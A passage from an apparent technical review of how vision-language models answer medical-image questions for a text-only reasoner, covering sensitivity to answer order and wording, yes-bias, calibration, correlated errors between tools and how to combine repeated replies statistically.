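With pneumonia listed first, MedGemma gave 44 wrong replies and had an F1 score of 0.21, so it identified only 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases. With pneumonia listed second, it identified 25. It classified all 50 healthy X-rays correctly both times. A reasoner would have received "no pneumonia" 94 times with the first order, 44 of them false, and 75 times with the second, 25 of them false.

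Listing the disease second does not always help. On brain tumours, the same reversal lowered MedGemma's score from 90 to 78. In both tasks, the model named the disease more often when it was the second option. That helped with pneumonia, which MedGemma tended to miss, but on brain scans it led the model to report tumours in at least 21 of the 50 healthy patients.

Gemma's main problem was that it refused to answer 84 of the 100 direct questions about pneumonia. It refused only one when it had to choose between "no pneumonia" and "pneumonia". A reasoner might take a refusal to mean that the X-ray is unclear, even though another wording would have produced an answer. But that answer would have been right only about half the time, while 15 of Gemma's 16 answers to the direct questions were right, so the refusals may have been more useful than forced answers.

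LLaVA-Med scored 50 for every wording because, within each wording, it gave the same diagnosis for all 100 X-rays, a failure called prediction collapse. Its F1 score was 0 for the two questions with options, which means it chose "no pneumonia" for every image. For the other four questions the F1 score was 0.67, which means it reported pneumonia or an abnormality in every image. Because the wording alone determined the reply, a reasoner would have learned nothing about the patient from it.

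Accuracy can hide such changes. LLaVA chose "malignant" for 99 of the 100 skin images when "benign" was listed first, but for only one when "malignant" was listed first. Almost every diagnosis changed, yet the score only moved from 49 to 51. Shuffling the options on *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark of questions with images, changed accuracy by just 0.33 points. The models may have given steadier answers there, but a small change in average accuracy doesn't establish that.

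### Forcing a one-word answer

Without the one-word instruction, the order of the options barely changed how many pneumonia questions MedGemma answered correctly (63 and 62). But MedGemma now refused all 100 direct questions about pneumonia, and LLaVA refused every question that did not list options.

The one-word instruction makes a tool look more capable. Averaged over the four tasks, it raised MedGemma's correct replies from 44% to 64%, but it also raised wrong replies from 21% to 36%. LLaVA's correct replies rose from about 17% to 57%, and its wrong replies from 11% to 43%. For both models, fewer than 60% of the additional answers were right, on tasks where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A reasoner that receives only "yes" or "no" cannot tell these near-guesses from answers the tool would have given anyway.

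The format also affects which tool looks best. In *Aloe-Vision* (2026), every model scored higher on multiple-choice medical questions than on open ones. The largest Aloe-Vision model scored 77.6% on multiple-choice questions and 49.6% on open ones. *PathOPEN* (2026) ranks six models on questions about tissue images and finds that their rankings in the two formats are only weakly correlated, at 0.20 on average over three datasets. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but a designer who plans to use yes-or-no questions should test candidate tools with yes-or-no questions.

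### Synonyms, tone and denials

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested wording on a much larger scale, with 92,856 rewordings of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A language model checked that each rewording kept the meaning. Across nine VLMs, rewording changed the yes-or-no answer 3% to 37% of the time, depending on the model.

Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed about 6% to 8% of answers. Rewording "Is there X?" as "Is there any sign of X?" or a similar phrase changed 25% to 35%. This is a problem when a language model writes the questions, because it could easily use either wording for the same question.

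Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of the effect in MedGemma to an internal feature that responds to formal language. "Is cardiomegaly present?" activates it strongly, but "Big heart?" barely does. When the feature is active, the model is more likely to answer "no". Removing the feature's contribution restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases where a rewording had changed it, so tone is only one of several causes.

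Converting every question to the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" lowered MedGemma's rate of changed answers from 15.6% to 12.4%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.6%. MedGemma ran without random sampling, so identical questions about the same image should get identical answers. The remaining changes suggest that the conversion was incomplete, perhaps because different names for the same finding remained in the questions.

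A fixed question template can also bias every reply in the same direction. "Is X present?" is one of the formal phrasings that push MedGemma towards "no", so a reasoner that always used it would receive replies that were more consistent but biased towards "no". Consistent replies may also not depend on the X-ray. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports this problem in several models whose answers rarely changed with the wording.

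Answer options can also lead a model to deny a finding when asked which finding is present. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models which of three options described a chest X-ray. For an X-ray showing consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, the options might be the correct finding ("consolidation"), its denial ("no consolidation") and another finding ("atelectasis"). The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma chose the denial in 153 of 235 questions and answered 31.5% correctly. A larger version of MedGemma chose the denial 105 times, GPT-4o 25 times and LLaVA-Med never. The models could often identify the right finding when no option was a denial.

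In such cases the reasoner receives the opposite of what the X-ray shows, in an ordinary medical phrase. Fang and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that replaces the denial with the finding when the question asks what is present. This raised MedGemma's accuracy to 96.6%, but the finding was present in every question in this test, so the replacement was always correct. For a patient without consolidation, the same rule would turn a correct "no consolidation" into a false report. Removing denials from the list avoids this problem, but the tool then needs another way to report that none of the findings is present.

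### Why yes-or-no questions look safer than they are

The strongest evidence for narrow questions comes from *HalluCXR*, which tested six models on 856 chest X-rays from 220 patients. In three separate requests for each X-ray, each model had to describe all findings, say whether one named finding was present, and suggest possible diagnoses. A program compared the 15,408 replies with labels for 12 findings and counted a hallucination if a reply included an absent finding or missed one it should have reported.

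The five models that write free text had hallucination rates of 82% to 97% for full descriptions and 21% to 65% for yes-or-no questions, an average drop of 55 percentage points. The researchers recommend yes-or-no questions as an easy first defence against hallucination wherever the clinical task allows them.

Much of this fall could occur even if the tool read the X-rays no better. Suppose that a tool is wrong about each of the 12 findings 20% of the time, and that the errors are independent. Its answer to a question about one finding is wrong 20% of the time. A description that covers all 12 contains at least one error with probability

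$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 0.93$$

The measured rate would fall by 73 points with no change in the tool's ability. Real errors are not independent, so the exact figure would differ. But a short reply has fewer chances to include a false finding. Across the whole study, replies with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters and those without averaged 402. Among the yes-or-no replies, length did not help predict errors.

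The choice of questions also makes some of the tools look more accurate than they are. The named finding was present in 79% of the yes-or-no questions, so a tool that ignored the X-ray and always answered "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time, which is almost exactly the same as the two lowest error rates in the study.

| Tool | Wrong yes-or-no replies (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
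| Always answers "yes" | 21.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9 | 50.0 |
| BiomedCLIP | 27.6 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0 | 54.8 |

GPT-5.1 made more errors than the two models at the top, but its answers were far more informative. The two columns together imply that it detected about 67% of the findings that were present and ruled out about 81% of those that were absent. Gemini 3 Flash detected about 98% but ruled out only about 7%. Qwen2-VL had the opposite bias and usually answered "no", with a sensitivity of 20.8% and a specificity of 88.8%.

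These biases matter more when the questions resemble ordinary screening. If only 5% of the named findings were present, as in the earlier example of the collapsed lung, GPT-5.1 would be wrong about 20% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 88%. A designer who chose the tool with the fewest errors in *HalluCXR* would have picked the wrong one for such screening. A simple precaution is to report every score alongside the scores of two dummy tools, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no", as *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* does.

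### Stated confidence and second opinions

The reasoner cannot always recognise bad replies by asking the tool how confident it is. *HalluCXR* asked the models for a confidence between 0% and 100% in every request. Qwen2-VL stated 100% in 89% of its replies, and 73.6% of those replies contained a hallucination. Its calibration error was 72.5 points, compared with 41.1 for GPT-5.1, 28.2 for LLaVA-NeXT, 18.1 for BiomedCLIP and 11.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures cover all three kinds of request.

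Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest calibration error, even though it answered "yes" to nearly every yes-or-no question. "Yes" is the correct answer to 79% of these questions, so a tool that always answered "yes" with 79% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but its replies would provide no information about the X-ray.

Consulting a second tool helps only if the two make different mistakes. The researchers measured how strongly errors coincided for each pair of models, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that the models always fail together. The average was 0.46, with a range of 0.11 to 0.82. The highest value was for Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, which both tended to answer "yes". A reasoner that consulted both would often receive the same error twice and could mistake this for confirmation.

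When the six models voted on findings, requiring at least three of them to report a finding, instead of just one, reduced the rate of false findings from 33% to 5% but raised the share of real findings missed from 12% to 53%.

### Questions about real and invented findings

Pairs of questions with different correct answers easily expose a tool that always gives the same answer. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs in ProbMed, a benchmark of 57,132 questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each question about a real feature of an image, such as a lesion in the right temporal lobe, is paired with one about an invented feature, such as a lesion in the right thalamus. A tool gets credit only if it answers "yes" to the real feature and "no" to the invented one. A tool that always answers "yes" therefore gets half of the paired questions right but earns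 no credit for any pair.

GPT-4o answered 76.3% of the individual questions correctly but only 55.6% under the paired rule. For LLaVA-v1, the scores were 55.8% and 19.3%. Questions about diseases and other findings were much harder than questions about the organ or type of scan. On the harder questions, GPT-4o scored 29.3% under the paired rule, less than the 35.7% that Yan and colleagues calculated for random guessing. The twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores don't show how well current tools perform, but the scoring method is still useful. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) combines it with a more direct measure of bias, the difference between how often a model answers "yes" and how often "yes" is correct.

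These question pairs work in a benchmark because the researchers know which finding was invented. A reasoner could ask the tool similar pairs, but without that information it couldn't treat two "yes" replies as a contradiction, since a patient can have two lesions.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tested the effect of the question by keeping 540 everyday images fixed and having a language model write four new questions for each. Three drew on the original question or on simpler sub-questions, and the fourth drew on the image alone. All eleven VLMs did worst on the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%.

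Singla and colleagues attribute the fall to phrasing that gives away less of the answer. The images are the same, but the questions differ in meaning as well as wording. A language model rated the difficulty of the fourth version at 4.07 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.50 for the originals. Human reviewers also had to correct 43% of the fourth version's reference answers, compared with 12% to 22% for the other new versions. The drop therefore reflects both phrasing and difficulty. *PSF-Med* provides cleaner evidence about wording because its rewordings keep the meaning.

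The experiment with worked examples is more relevant to a reasoner that asks step by step. For one of the new versions, adding the sub-questions and their correct answers to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 18 points. These answers were simple visual facts, which a real vision tool would have to supply itself, sometimes incorrectly.

### Choosing a safer wording automatically

If some wordings invite guesses, a program could look for better ones. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask4VG*, built a system that does this for medical questions. It puts the same question to a VLM with four images: the original, an altered copy, a blank image and an image from another case. If the answers are similar, the question probably invites the model to answer from habit. With $y_o$, $y_p$, $y_b$ and $y_m$ as the four answers in that order, the risk score is

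$$\hat{H} = \alpha\,[1 - D(y_o, y_p)] + \beta\,\mathrm{Sim}(y_o, y_b) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Sim}(y_o, y_m)$$

Here $D$ measures how different two answers are, $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar they are, and the Greek letters are weights. Another term penalises wrong answers when the correct one is known. Zhu and colleagues trained a second model to predict this risk score. Ask4VG then generates several rewordings, and the VLM answers the one with the lowest predicted risk.

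On about 269 test questions from VQA-RAD, a set of clinicians' questions about radiology images, accuracy rose from 33.7% to 35.6%, or about five more correct answers. The risk score fell from 0.658 to 0.623. The system reworded only about a fifth of the questions. On 300 questions from another dataset, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 39.3%, also five more correct answers. Differences this small could be due to chance.

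Rewording every question without using the risk score raised the risk to 0.696. Small edits could lower or raise the risk. Adding "on the CT image" to "Is the mass hyperdense?" lowered it, but changing "Are the lungs normal appearing?" to "Are the lungs on this chest X-ray normal?" raised it. A designer who writes a more "visual" template by intuition could easily raise the risk.

The risk score has weaknesses too. It treats identical answers for two people's images as a warning sign, even when neither person has a collapsed lung and a good tool should answer "no" for both. It also penalises a tool for keeping its answer after a harmless change to the image. When Zhu and colleagues chose wordings by measured instead of predicted risk, the risk fell further, to 0.606, but accuracy was no better than before, at 35.2%, so lower risk does not reliably mean more correct answers. A text-only reasoner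 has no images to swap, so the designer would have to run this procedure in advance or build it into the vision tool.

### Template features that could help

A reasoner can check a vision tool without seeing the image by asking it a question and then the exact opposite. McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether each X-ray was normal and, separately, whether it was abnormal. LLaVA's scores imply that it judged 45 of the 100 X-rays abnormal in reply to the first question but only 4 in reply to the second. It therefore contradicted itself on at least 41 X-rays, which a reasoner with both replies could have noticed. LLaVA-Med would have passed this check, because it judged every X-ray abnormal both times. The question with two options would have revealed the problem, because LLaVA-Med then chose "no pneumonia" for the same images.

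Reversing the options gives a similar check. A reasoner given both of MedGemma's replies about pneumonia would have had conflicting answers for at least 19 patients, all of whom had the disease. But for another 19 to 25 of the 50 patients with pneumonia, both replies would have been "no pneumonia". Comparing the replies to two versions of a question can rule out some unstable replies, but agreement cannot confirm a diagnosis. McLaughlin and colleagues used these variations to measure the models' reliability, and did not test whether a reasoner would make better decisions with both replies.

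An explicit "cannot tell" option would let the tool decline when the image does not support an answer. ChatCaptioner's instruction to admit uncertainty served this purpose for everyday photographs. In medicine, most direct tests of such an option use written exam questions without images. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) adds it to questions with and without the necessary information, and *CLEAR* (2026) compares "none of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance" across 17 language models. Reasoning step by step made most of those models more likely to abstain.

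The answer format can change how often a vision model declines to answer. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that, on 200 skin images with the main lesion covered, MedGemma declined to diagnose only 12% when it had to answer directly, but 72% when it had to describe the image first. On unanswerable questions about non-medical images, *VisionTrap* (2025) reports that GPT-4o declined 57% of one group when the questions came with answer options and 89% without them. A strict answer format can thus suppress refusals that would indicate to the language model that the image doesn't support an answer. Covering a lesion is an extreme case, however, and these tests do not establish how often a tool would decline when a real scan is merely blurred or ambiguous.

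## How a wrong reply becomes a wrong conclusion

The final answer can be right despite a false reply, or wrong even when every reply is true. The most direct evidence comes from VISTA, whose reasoner cannot see the image and may ask only certain kinds of question, but VISTA's images are of everyday scenes. Most of the medical studies below tested models that received the image, so they show which mistakes occur with medical images but not how often a text-only reasoner would make them.

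### Four ways to miss a collapsed lung

Suppose an X-ray shows a small collapse of the right lung. A thin white line marks the lung's edge, and the strip between this line and the ribs contains no lung markings (the fine shadows of blood vessels). There are four ways the reasoner could still conclude that the lung has not collapsed.

When asked whether a thin white line marks the edge of the right lung, the tool may wrongly reply that there is none, and the reasoner then reasonably rules out a collapse. The tool may also report a finding that isn't there. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which classifies the mistakes of AI models on radiology images, lists both missed and invented findings. Good reasoning does not protect against either error. In one case from *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), MedGemma misread a mammogram as normal and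 correctly chose the category for a normal mammogram. When four models had to choose such a category, their choice and explanation agreed with each other but were both wrong in 56% to 92% of cases.

A true reply may omit the decisive detail. If the reasoner asks for a description of the right lung, the tool may reply that it contains no hazy or solid areas, which is correct but leaves out the white line. *M3CoTBench* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a model describing a blood cell focused on the shape of the nucleus and neglected the granules that defined the cell type. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) suggests a general cause, which is that putting subtle medical findings into words can reduce them to coarse or ambiguous text.

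The template may lack the necessary question. If the reasoner can ask only about hazy areas, fluid and the size of the heart, it will never ask about the line, so even a perfect tool may not mention it. A reasoner limited to Step-CoT's first six questions would miss an enlarged heart for the same reason.

Finally, the reasoner may misread a correct reply. For example, the tool might report no lung markings near the right ribs, and the reasoner might take this as good news. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) isolates this mistake. A language model had to judge whether an X-ray report agreed with an image classifier's scores, which it received as text. Without training for the task, it flagged 224 of 262 inconsistent pairs but also 210 of 262 consistent ones. Training on 1,816 examples made it much more accurate. A better image classifier could not explain the improvement,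 so the untrained model must have misread usable evidence.

A doctor who read only the transcript could catch the misread reply, because the evidence for the right diagnosis is in the text. A missing question might also stand out to someone who knows what a full examination includes. But a reply that is false or omits a detail looks like any other, and the doctor would have to check the X-ray to find the error.

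### What caused VISTA's wrong answers

Ye and colleagues had two raters label each of the 100 wrong VISTA answers mentioned earlier, and a specialist settled disagreements. They attributed 56% of the errors to the vision tool, 28% to the reasoner and 13% to other causes. These figures add up to 97%. They put the missing three points down to rounding, but percentages of exactly 100 answers don't need rounding.

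The raters gave each conversation one of seven labels. Three were for errors by the tool: a wrong reply to a simple query, a wrong reply to a query it should have refused, or a refusal to answer a simple query. Three were for errors by the reasoner: a logical error despite sufficient and correct information, a guess without enough information, or a mix-up of the answer options. The seventh was "other". No label covered a true reply that omits the decisive detail, so such cases may have been labelled "guess" or "other". Ye and colleagues report only the totals for the tool, the reasoner and "other", so readers cannot tell how many of the tool's errors were false replies and how many were needless refusals.

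The sample contains only wrong answers, so it leaves out conversations in which the tool made a mistake and the reasoner still answered correctly. It therefore does not show how often a false reply leads to a wrong answer.

Vision errors may make up a smaller share of the total in medicine. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists labelled 100 wrong answers to questions from a neurology benchmark. They attributed 51% to faulty reasoning from correctly observed features, 27% to missed or misread features, 13% to invented findings and 9% to missing medical knowledge. The missed, misread and invented findings together account for 40% of the errors, compared with 56% for vision errors in VISTA. The two results are not directly comparable because the models in the neurology study saw the images. Still, they suggest that many diagnostic errors would remain even with a better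 vision tool.

### Conclusions that need several correct replies

Suppose that a diagnosis depends on five replies, each of which is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

To make all five right 95% of the time, the tool would need an accuracy of about 99% on each.

If mistakes are correlated, this figure, the chance that all five replies are right, can range from 75% to 95%, as long as each reply is right 95% of the time overall. It cannot fall below 75% because the chance of at least one mistake is at most 5 × 5% = 25%. It reaches 95% when the mistakes all fall on the same X-rays, perhaps because these are blurred.

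How the reasoner uses the replies can make a larger difference. Let $r$ be the chance that it reaches the right conclusion when all five replies are right, and $c$ the chance that it does so when at least one is wrong. Then

$$P(\text{right conclusion}) \approx 0.77\,r + 0.23\,c$$

With $r = 1$ and $c = 0$, the result is 77%. If later evidence lets the reasoner recover from half of the flawed conversations, $c$ is 0.5 and the result rises to 89%. If the reasoner never recovers and also misreads one in ten sets of correct replies, the result falls to 70%.

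Later evidence can correct a false reply when it bears on the same finding and the reasoner uses it. For instance, if the tool wrongly replies that there is no white line, the reasoner could still check for a collapsed lung by asking whether lung markings reach the ribs. But the false reply may lead it to stop considering a collapsed lung and ask about pneumonia. The tool could then answer every remaining question correctly without correcting the mistake.

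A reasoner may also receive contrary evidence and ignore it. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a patient with smoking-related lung inflammation whose early scans and cell samples suggested cancer. The model kept to this interpretation even after the lesion shrank and a biopsy suggested it was not cancer. M3CoTBench also found that later reasoning steps tended to rationalise an early mistake in a description.

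*Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) measures how many of the steps after a model's first failure also fail, and concludes that early failures on medical questions cause later ones. Difficult images could explain some of this pattern, since they make every step more likely to fail. VISTA's vision tool never receives its own earlier replies, which blocks one way for mistakes to spread. But the reasoner does receive them, and can base its next question on a false one.

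### What a second "yes" adds

Several replies about the same finding should make a diagnosis more certain, but only if their mistakes are sufficiently independent. Suppose that 10% of patients have a collapsed lung, and that the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Among 1,000 patients, it correctly replies "yes" for 90 of the 100 with a collapsed lung and wrongly replies "yes" for 180 of the other 900. After one "yes", the chance of disease is

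$$\frac{90}{90 + 180} \approx 33\%$$

Suppose a second, equally accurate tool examines the 270 patients for whom the first tool replied "yes". If its mistakes are independent of the first tool's, it replies "yes" for 81 of the 90 patients with the disease and 36 of the 180 without it. The chance of disease after two "yes" replies is then 81 out of 117, or 69%. If the second tool only repeats the first tool's replies, all 270 patients get a second "yes", and the chance stays at 33%.

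Independence here means that, among patients with the same true condition, one tool's reply does not help predict the other's. Across all patients, two accurate tools will often agree because both are right.

The same calculation is easier to extend when written in odds. The odds of disease start at 1 to 9, and each independent "yes" multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the odds are 0.5 after one "yes" and 2.25 after two.

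A language model may not combine the numbers in this way. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested how models revise an answer after receiving outside evidence. On arithmetic problems, the models gave their initial beliefs only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. If a reasoner gave the 10% prevalence a weight of 0.4, the odds after one "yes" would be $(1/9)^{0.4} \times 4.5 \approx 1.87$, and it would put the chance of disease at 65% instead of 33%. Nobody has established that a reasoner treats prevalence like an initial guess in arithmetic, so this example only illustrates how large the error could be.

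### When two replies share some of their mistakes

Most pairs of replies fall between full independence and exact repetition. A simple model of these cases assumes that the second reply copies the first with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise an independent reading with the same accuracy. The correlation between the two replies is then $\rho$ among patients with the disease, and also among those without it.

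After a first "yes", the chance of a second is $\rho + 0.9(1-\rho)$ for a patient with the disease and $\rho + 0.2(1-\rho)$ for a patient without it. The odds of disease after two "yes" replies are therefore

$$0.5 \times \frac{0.9 + 0.1\rho}{0.2 + 0.8\rho}$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Chance of disease after two "yes" replies | Share of first false alarms that the second reply contradicts |
|---|---|---|
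| 0 | 69% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 41% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 8% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% |

Even a modest correlation makes agreement much weaker evidence. *HalluCXR* found an average correlation of 0.46 between models' errors. If that figure could be used for $\rho$, two "yes" replies would mean a 45% chance of disease.

In this model, a second reply that disagrees with the first is as informative as an independent reading. A copied reply always matches the first, so a "no" after a "yes" must come from a fresh reading. It lowers the chance of disease from 33% to 6% whatever the correlation, but highly correlated replies rarely disagree.

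A formula for numerical measurements extends the idea to any number of reports. Let $k$ reports have normally distributed errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair. The variance of their average is $\sigma^2[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$. The average of $m$ independent reports has variance $\sigma^2/m$, so the $k$ reports are worth

$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As $k$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand reports are worth fewer than two independent ones.

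Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, when each is a yes-or-no report that is right 65% of the time. They are worth 3 at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at full correlation. The formula gives slightly higher values at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, which are 1.88 and 1.36.

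They also tested whether language models make this adjustment when the prompt states how reliable and how correlated the reports are. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, which ran without extended reasoning, counted three fully correlated reports as about 2.9 independent ones. An instruction to count each source only once made Haiku more accurate in that case, but it made all three models less accurate when the reports were independent. A reasoner that questions a vision tool faces a harder problem, because it isn't told how correlated the tool's replies are.

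### Asking the same tool again

The correlation is likely to be very high when both replies come from the same tool. If the tool runs without random sampling, as VISTA's does, repeating a question produces the same reply and adds no information. A reworded question is still answered by the same model looking at the same image, so a tool that cannot pick up a faint white line will usually miss it however the question describes it.

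Tests of other models on other tasks support this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models make rough numerical estimates without images. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. By the formula above, ten answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and ten from different models to about 1.6.

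Sadanandan and Behzadan asked LLaVA-Rad, a radiology VLM, reworded questions about chest X-rays. On 721 of 732 questions from a Spanish dataset, it gave the same answer to every wording. For all 721, the answer also stayed the same when they removed the X-ray. A reasoner that treats agreement between wordings as confirmation could therefore accept a guess based on the question alone.

Rewording a question helps mainly when the replies contradict each other, as in the earlier checks with opposite questions, but the contradiction does not show which reply is false.

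A different tool, or a question about a different sign, offers a better chance of catching a mistake. In an example from *RadAgents* (2025), a measurement tool located the windpipe on a chest X-ray correctly but wrongly labelled it central. A VLM's output contradicted this, so the system looked up three similar cases and concluded that the windpipe was displaced to the right.

In VISTA's recovery example, a text-only reasoner does this with a single tool. The question was how many people an image showed, and the image contained two sculptures and no people. The reasoner first asked what was in the image, and the tool replied that there were two sculptures. It then asked how many people there were, and the tool replied "Two". The reasoner detected the conflict and kept asking. It asked for the number of people three times in all and got "Two" each time. When it asked whether there were any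 people, the tool replied "No", and the reasoner correctly answered zero.

Repeating the count did not help. The reasoner recovered because different kinds of questions, about what the image contained and whether anyone was in it, got true replies that contradicted the count. Ye and colleagues chose this conversation to show that recovery is possible, so it does not show how often recovery happens.

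In another of their examples, the question was whether a person was stretching one arm or both above their head. The tool wrongly replied that the person was extending both arms. When the reasoner asked specifically about arms above the head, the tool replied "Both arms". The second reply matched the first, and the reasoner gave the wrong answer.

A tool and a reasoner can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they have the same developer or architecture, or if both are generally accurate. On one set of tests, a Llama VLM and a related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Kawada and Kellis found that language models adopt a false answer more readily when it is a mistake they were already likely to make. A reasoner from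 the same model family as its vision tool, as in VISTA's main experiments, may therefore be less likely to question the tool's typical errors. Neither study tested a reasoner using a vision tool from its own family.

### Sub-questions that correct and sub-questions that mislead

*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, BG and colleagues, 2023) measured both the benefit and the harm of asking extra questions. BLIP-2, the VLM that ChatCaptioner used, first answered a question about an image. A second model then wrote a simpler sub-question. BLIP-2 answered it, then answered the original question again with this exchange in its prompt. Most of the models that wrote sub-questions could not see the image, but BLIP-2 could, so the model that gave the final answer was not a text-only reasoner.

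The error correction rate $E_{CR}$ is the share of initially wrong answers that became right. The error induction rate $E_{IC}$ is the share of initially right answers that became wrong. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, the change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,E_{CR} - a\,E_{IC}$$

On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, sub-questions corrected 12% to 21% of the wrong answers and spoiled 29% to 49% of the right ones, depending on the models. The highest correction rate, 21%, came with 30% of the right answers spoiled. BLIP-2 had answered only 23% of the questions correctly at first, so these rates still imply a gain of about nine percentage points. At the same rates, a model that was right more than about 40% of the time would lose accuracy, and one that was right 80% of the time would lose about 20 points.

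Khan and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the first answer if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold, and using a sub-question otherwise. The table gives the best results for the larger version of BLIP-2 on three medical datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with the rule (%) | Questions reconsidered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 5.1 | 31.4 | 99 |
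| PathVQA (tissue images) | 5.6 | 29.0 | 99 |
| SLAKE (medical images) | 22.6 | 33.0 | 42 |

These gains are weaker evidence than they look. Initial accuracy was very low, and Khan and colleagues report results for the threshold that worked best, which a designer would not know in advance. On two of the datasets, the rule selected almost every question for reconsideration. The best result on PathVQA came from the smallest question-writing model, with 80 million parameters, although many of the small models' sub-questions were gibberish. Something other than useful visual facts must explain part of the improvement, perhaps a change in the form of BLIP-2's answers.

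Another of their experiments, on everyday photographs, is more informative about a text-only reasoner. Without the image, the language model inside BLIP-2 answered 63.8% of questions correctly. With one sub-question and its correct answer, both written by people, its accuracy rose to 81.5%, slightly above the 79.1% that the full BLIP-2 reached with the image alone. The full BLIP-2 rose to 89.8% with the same help, but only to 83.9% when it had to answer the sub-questions itself. It did just as well, at 84.1%, when given the sub-questions without answers, so its own replies added nothing overall.

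The rule also requires a model to identify when it needs help. *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four VLMs could tell when to break a question down, using 200 simple and 200 complex questions about everyday images. The models were right 47% to 58% of the time, close to chance. Training raised this to between 62% and 75%.

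*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (Amjith, 2026) describes a small VLM trained to write and answer its own sub-questions. On 500 questions about photographs, it fixed 69 of the original model's errors and introduced 42 new ones, which raised accuracy from 46.8% to 52.2%. But a model with the same training and no sub-questions reached 51.6%, so the sub-questions added only about three correct answers. On simple scenes of geometric shapes, the self-questioning model scored 97.6% when it answered directly and 81.0% when it had to write sub-questions first.

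Extra reasoning steps can also introduce errors when models answer medical questions without images. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), instructing MedGemma to reason step by step on 4,183 questions corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 correct ones wrong. In one case, the model identified organophosphate poisoning and its antidote, atropine, then kept reasoning and chose a drug that would have made the patient worse.

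## Whether the language model can tell that replies are unreliable

A language model could cope with false replies if it knew which ones to doubt. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called VisualNoiseQA. A language model that cannot see the image questions a vision tool that is often wrong, and is told with each reply how consistently the tool gives that answer. The model may ask any question, and the images are not clinical. The medical studies described below tested vision tools alone.

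### A reply and a count

One example question is where a woman is standing in relation to a man. The tool replies that she is behind him, but also that the two are walking arm in arm, which would be difficult if one were behind the other. A language model that notices the conflict can work out that they are probably side by side. A weaker model asks the tool to confirm its first reply, gets a false confirmation, and answers wrongly.

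Whenever the reasoner sends a query, a program puts it to the tool five times with random sampling, so the answers $a_1, \dots, a_5$ can differ. The program picks one of them, $a$, at random and passes it on with a count of how many of the five have the same meaning:

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ has the same meaning as } a]$$

The count ranges from one, when none of the tool's other four answers matched the one the reasoner received, to five, when all of them did. It estimates from these five answers the tool's self-consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question. Another language model judges which answers match. On 100 sets of answers, its count equalled the consensus of two people 66 times and came within one of it 91 times, so the reasoner's warning signal is approximate.

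The vision tools are two small VLMs, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (which VISTA also used). The multiple-choice questions come from five existing datasets. SeedBench covers everyday scenes and FigureQA covers charts, while MMStar, CVQA and ReasonVQA also require academic, cultural or encyclopedic knowledge. Each combination of dataset and tool has 100 questions, for a total of 1,000.

### How the choice of questions affects the scores

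Nguyen and colleagues asked the tool each candidate question directly 11 times, and kept the question only if the tool chose the right option one to five times. A person who could not see the image then questioned the tool, and the candidate question stayed in the benchmark only if that person found the right answer.

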